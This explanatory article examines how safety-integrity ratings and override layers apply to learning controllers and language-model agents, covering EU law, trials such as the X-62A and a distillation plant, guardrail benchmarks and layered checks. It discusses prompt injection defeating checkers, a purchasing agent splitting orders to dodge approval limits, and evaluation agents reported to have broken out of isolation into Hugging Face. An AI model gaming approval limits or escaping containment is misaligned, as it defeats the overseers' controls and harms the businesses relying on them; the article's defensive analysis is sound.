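The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve a notified body in assessing it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose.

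Suppose a factory has a robot arm with a learned controller and a conventional override layer that stops the arm near people. The special rule doesn't cover the override layer, because that layer doesn't use machine learning. If a neural network decided when to stop the arm, the rule could apply. The wording is open to dispute when developers train a network once and then freeze it, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

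A self-evolving control system still must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. An override layer is one way to enforce the limits on task and space, so the manufacturer may need one even though the law doesn't mention a SIL.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants.

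The Act, as adopted in 2024, counts a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A learned controller could therefore qualify even if engineers place it outside the safety function and give it no SIL. A company can't assume that a well-rated override layer takes its agent out of the Act's scope.

The AI Act also affects retraining, because a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Planned changes don't count as substantial if the provider describes them in advance and the first assessment covers them. TR 5469 similarly suggests that safety planning include a protocol for changes to the model. For the reactor, such a protocol could state how far the agent may change and which tests each version must pass. It could spare the company a new legal assessment after every update, but it would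 not show that the old miss probability still holds.

### Trains, a chemical plant and a fighter aircraft

Railways have long used the arrangement that this approach needs. Erskine and Milburn describe how automatic train operation drives the train, while a separate system, automatic train protection, intervenes if the train exceeds its speed or movement limits. The protection system is fail-safe and does not depend on how well the other system drives. Current driving systems follow fixed rules, but in principle a learning agent could replace them.

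Rio Tinto's AutoHaul project runs driverless iron ore trains through a remote part of Western Australia, and its safety case satisfied the national rail safety regulator. Erskine and Milburn caution that the project has not solved every problem of monitoring the track on an open railway. Train protection can enforce a speed limit, but it can't detect a person or a fallen tree. A learning agent that drove such a train would therefore need another safeguard against obstacles, which might well depend on learned perception.

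The best-known industrial use of reinforcement learning is closer to the reactor example. In January and February 2022, an agent developed by the Japanese company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology controlled distillation at a chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional automatic control had not worked for this part of the process, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023.

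Yokogawa's announcements focused on product quality and energy savings. They did not give a SIL for any system that could override the agent, and did not report the number of interventions. The trial shows that a plant owner was willing to put such an agent in control and keep it there. It provides little evidence about safety ratings, because 35 days without an accident are consistent with a rate of several accidents a year.

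In the United States, learning agents have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

A pilot who can take over is a safeguard, but isn't an automatic safety function with a SIL. A person may also intervene wrongly. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice on the road and so takes over from a cautious automated car.

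The programme also had just 21 flights. Even if none had needed the safety pilot, the 3/p rule would show only that fewer than about one flight in seven needs one. The actual evidence is weaker because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

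## Blocking the actions of software agents

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into a *software agent* by letting it call tools, which are programs that send an email, run code or pay an invoice. They train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completed tasks. An override layer between the agent and its tools can check each call before the tool carries it out. Developers usually call this layer a *guardrail*.

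*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that compares quotes from suppliers, drafts orders and sends them for approval. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes 5,000 tool calls a day and one in a thousand is unsafe. The method used for the reactor needs a list of unsafe states, a demand rate, a safe state and a miss probability, and all four are harder to obtain for this agent.

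### Unsafe states

The reactor had one limit, 180 °C, but the purchasing agent could pay a fraudster, reveal a confidential price, favour one supplier unfairly or order the wrong part, and nobody can be sure that this list is complete. Whether a call is unsafe may also depend on facts outside the computer. For example, an order for 10,000 valves is correct if the factory needs them.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineering is *downstream*, which means it assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Work on the most capable general-purpose models is typically *upstream* and concerns questions beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control. A SIL is a downstream claim because it belongs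 to a function that protects particular equipment against a particular hazard. A developer therefore can't supply a SIL for a language model that may write poems for one customer and pay invoices for another, but the company that uses the model to pay invoices might obtain one for a specific protective function.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guarding an unreliable component depends on well-defined requirements, because otherwise the guard can't recognise an error. For general-purpose AI they rely more on *resilience*, the ability to recover from harm and adapt afterwards. They add that resilience can't be directly applied where failures would be irreversible or too damaging. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention tends to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more AI, and argue that it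 should move back toward safe use.

### Thousands of actions a day

The purchasing agent makes five unsafe calls a day, so the SIL table for rare demands doesn't apply. To stay below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, the override layer could miss only about 1 unsafe call in 21,000, even if its hardware never failed. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 62,500 unsafe calls without a miss, or 34 years of operation.

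Those calls would also have to be independent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of a language-model agent depends on the text before it, so the usual statistical bounds don't apply directly. For example, if the agent misreads a contract in the morning, it may propose the same unsafe order all day.

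A layer that checks one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. Koch notes that each step may look harmless while the whole sequence is unacceptable. For example, if purchases above €5,000 need approval, the agent can split a €9,000 order into two of €4,500. If approval takes two days and the reward favours speed, training will make split orders more common, even if nobody intends it.

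### A safe state for software

The reactor can stay at 150 °C indefinitely with the heater off, but a software agent's job may be unsafe to leave half-finished. Blocking an action usually leaves things as they were, which is safe if the action was sending an email. However, if the agent has already cancelled the contract with the old supplier and the layer then blocks the order to the new one, the factory runs out of parts.

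Engineers have to create a safe state. They could hold all the steps of a job as drafts and carry them out together once every step has passed the safety check, or record how to undo each step. Neither method helps after a payment to a fraudster or the release of a secret.

The time available also matters. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. An engineer would need to compare how quickly someone can stop the purchasing agent with how quickly it can do damage. The agent makes a call about every 17 seconds, so if a person takes ten minutes to answer an alert, about 35 more calls go through.

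### Published detection rates

Researchers have measured how well several guardrails and language models recognise unsafe actions. The guardrail ShieldAgent checks an agent's actions against rules extracted from policy documents. Bensalem and colleagues cite a rule recall of 90.1% for it. If this is the share of rule violations it catches, it misses 9.9%, which is just inside the SIL 1 band for rare demands. If an agent made five unsafe calls a day, ShieldAgent would let one through about every two days. That is about 0.02 unsafe calls an hour, roughly 2,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1 in the table for frequent demands.

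Bensalem and colleagues also cite AgentSpec, in which engineers write the rules in a small special-purpose language, and they cite tests of whether language models notice requests outside their assigned task. Koch cites ToolSafe, which checks each step an agent takes, and WebGuard, which tests whether models recognise risky actions on websites. The last column here compares only the number with the rare-demand table, and none of these systems has a SIL.

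| Checker | Published result | Fraction missed | Matching band |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 90.1% rule recall | 0.099 | Edge of SIL 1 |
| AgentSpec, agents that write code | Prevents over 90% of unsafe executions | Below 0.1 | Edge of SIL 1 |
| ToolSafe, under attack | 65% fewer harmful tool calls | 0.35 | None |
| Models without special safeguards, in WebGuard | Recognise under 60% of high-risk actions | Above 0.4 | None |
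| Models spotting out-of-task requests, plain wording | Miss 12% | 0.12 | None |
| Models spotting out-of-task requests, disguised wording | Miss 71% | 0.71 | None |

AgentSpec also prevented every hazardous action in tests with agents that control robots. The number of tests determines how strong a claim this result supports. Thirty independent successes would be just enough to claim a miss probability below 0.1.

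The last two rows show why none of these figures should be carried over to real use. The models missed nearly six times as many requests when the wording disguised them. An agent that reads emails and web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has placed there (*prompt injection*). The attacker can keep trying until one version works, so the demands concentrate on whatever the checker handles worst. Unlike a valve's failure rate, the checker's can therefore rise because someone is looking for its weak points.

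### GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) measured guardrails on ordinary office work. Most of the researchers work for the agent company Vectara. They wrote 580 scenarios covering customer service, email, calendars, finance, business data and internal documents. Each scenario has a user's request, simulated tools and the correct sequence of calls. In 182 of them, the tools return a problem such as an error, incomplete data or an injected instruction. At least two people had to approve each scenario. The researchers ran six language models on three software platforms, and the best combination of model and platform succeeded in 74.8% of cases.

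They then added three checks before each tool call. One looks for missing or invalid details, one for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again up to twice. After that, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on one platform were:

| Result without guardrails | Scenarios | Result with guardrails |
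|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 succeeded, 121 still failed |
| Succeeded | 429 | 427 succeeded, 2 wrongly blocked |

The guardrails corrected 19.9% of the failures and spoiled 0.5% of the successes. They therefore reduced failures by a factor of 1.25, whereas SIL 1 requires a factor of at least 10. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benchmark counts mistakes in using tools, most of which would harm nobody. For this model and platform, 46% of the mistakes were necessary calls that the agent never made. Blocking can't supply a missing action, although the second check can prompt the agent to take it. The 80% of failures that remained is therefore not the probability of missing an unsafe action.

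The low rate of needless blocking is encouraging. The guardrails also improved all six models' scores more than adding safety instructions to the prompt did. The gains from the guardrails ranged from 2.8 to 7.7 points, while the instructions changed scores by between −0.3 and +5.5 points.

The percentages are less certain than they appear. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results. Its verdicts differed from those of human annotators in 4 of 60 sampled cases. At that error rate, about 39 of the 580 verdicts would be wrong, more than the 30 failures that the guardrails corrected. Many of these errors may cancel out because the same judge scored both conditions. But a judge and a guardrail built on one model may also make the same mistakes about which calls are correct, which would make the guardrail seem better than it is.

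The tasks were also short, averaging about two dependent steps. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on tasks with one step and 51.2 on tasks with seven, so an agent that works unsupervised for hours could easily do worse.

### When misses multiply and when they add

Several weak checkers can together work as a strong one if they guard against the same hazard. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, which they illustrate with a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first checks the plan before the robot moves, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the motion and stops the robot before it hits anyone.

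They assume for illustration that the layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, based loosely on published results for similar components. If all three layers guarded against the same hazard and failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band.

But these layers guard against different hazards. A perfect collision stop doesn't switch off a camera, so the robot is safe only if all three layers work. The failure probabilities then add, to at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23. How often the layers fail on the same tasks also affects both results:

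| Failures of the three layers | One shared hazard: all must fail | Different hazards: one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0 | 0.23 |
| Are independent | 0.0004 | 0.21 |
| Coincide as often as possible | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column applies to the care robot. The robot's figures are also probabilities per task, not per unsafe proposal, so they don't belong in the rare-demand table. At twenty tasks a day, a probability of 0.23 would mean up to 4.6 failures a day.

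Strong layers can't make up for a weak one here. If the second layer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the limit on failures rises from 0.23 to 0.38. Raising the other two layers' probabilities to 0.99 lowers the limit only to 0.27.

One of the paper's formulas is meant to give a minimum probability of safety but gives a maximum instead, an error that matters to an assessor. In the example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826, because the formula leaves out the 0.004 probability that all three layers fail together. The simpler minimum of 0.77, which corresponds to the 0.23 above, is correct.

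Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the necessary information arrives at different times. The instructions are available before the robot sets out, the state of a room only when the robot's sensors observe it, and the details of the robot's motion only while it moves. This is a good argument for checking at all three stages, but doing so doesn't strengthen the protection against any single hazard. A company that wants a low miss probability for collisions still needs a second, independent safeguard against them.

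### One language model guarding another

Many guardrails use a language model to judge the agent's actions, sometimes the same model that runs the agent. The agent and the guardrail can then fail for the same reason. If a misleading document leads the agent to accept a fraudulent invoice as genuine, a checker that reads the document may accept it too. In the table's middle column, complete overlap raises the probability of a joint failure from 0.0004 to 0.05, a factor of 125.

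Using a different model for the checker helps only partly. Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data and that all the layers examine the same plan. Limiting the checker's input may help more. A checker given only the proposed payment and the company's own records is not exposed to the misleading document, though it also lacks context that it might need for a difficult case.

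*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) allows analysts to multiply the benefits of several controls only when their effects are roughly separable. Analysts have to model overlapping controls together to avoid counting the same benefit twice. The paper measures benefit as the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, the same kind of ratio as a risk reduction factor. In a simulated warehouse robot, the controls reduced the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of about 1.5. The inputs were not calibrated to a real robot, but the example shows how the ratio exposes a weak set of controls that might look like several layers of defence on a checklist.

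A safety integrity claim for a language-model checker has to be based on a measured failure rate, as it does for guards that depend on learned perception. The checker's failure rate changes with the agent, the task and the attacker.

Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard if possible, then to contain it with fixed protection, and last to depend on warnings and human vigilance. For the purchasing agent, the best control is to deny it access to payments it doesn't need to make. Fixed limits in the payment system are the next best, followed by a language-model checker and then written instructions to the agent. Koch similarly doubts that filtering actions can make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools.

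### Fixed rules for payments and deletions

A fixed rule works well when the relevant facts are visible before the action, the rule is precise, and applying it takes little judgement. Koch adds that blocking in advance is most justified when a mistake would be hard to undo. Two of the purchasing agent's requirements meet these conditions: only approved suppliers may receive orders, and a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. The requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not meet them, so Koch leaves it to careful design, audits and human review. Koch's paper has no experiments, but its criteria are a practical way to decide which functions could have a SIL.

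The check for approved suppliers needs only a few lines of code. Like the reactor's temperature rule, it is simple enough to be possibly perfect, provided the agent can't edit the list or pay through another route. The payment system should therefore enforce the rule itself, using access rights the agent doesn't have.

The rule covers too little. For example, it doesn't stop a pointless €4,900 order from an approved supplier. A limit on total spending, say €20,000 a day, would cap the loss from such orders without any judgement about which are pointless. It would also limit the damage when a large order is split into smaller ones that each pass the check on individual purchases.

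For deletions, the system can instead make the action reversible. When the agent asks to delete a file, the system can move it to storage that the agent can't reach and erase it after 30 days, which gives people a month instead of 17 seconds to notice a mistake. This doesn't protect a job that needs the file immediately, so an engineer would still block the removal of files that other programs are using.

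A language-model checker can run before these rules, like the extra component in front of the robot arm's shield, and catch some of the harm that the rules don't describe. The safety claim still depends only on the fixed rules, so the company must limit it to what they enforce: no order to an unapproved supplier, no unapproved purchase above €5,000, and no more than €20,000 spent in a day.

### Isolation and safety cases

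All of these controls depend on the agent having no way to act except through the tools it has been given. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An analyst who had counted the evaluation's isolation as a protection layer would have overestimated how much it reduced the risk.

Isolating agents from each other also matters. If many copies of an agent run at once and can exchange messages, one copy can discover an unsafe action and share it, leading to hundreds of similar unsafe actions. This is a common cause failure, which an average failure rate per agent would not predict.

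In September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce a safety case before frontier training runs continue. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one during training makes sense because an agent that practises with real tools can cause harm long before its release. The agent keeps changing during the run, so the safety case would be stronger if it relied on limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as isolation, and included evidence that they work. Engineers could test isolation regularly by sending a harmless signal from inside and confirming that it doesn't get out, much as a technician proof-tests a shutdown valve.
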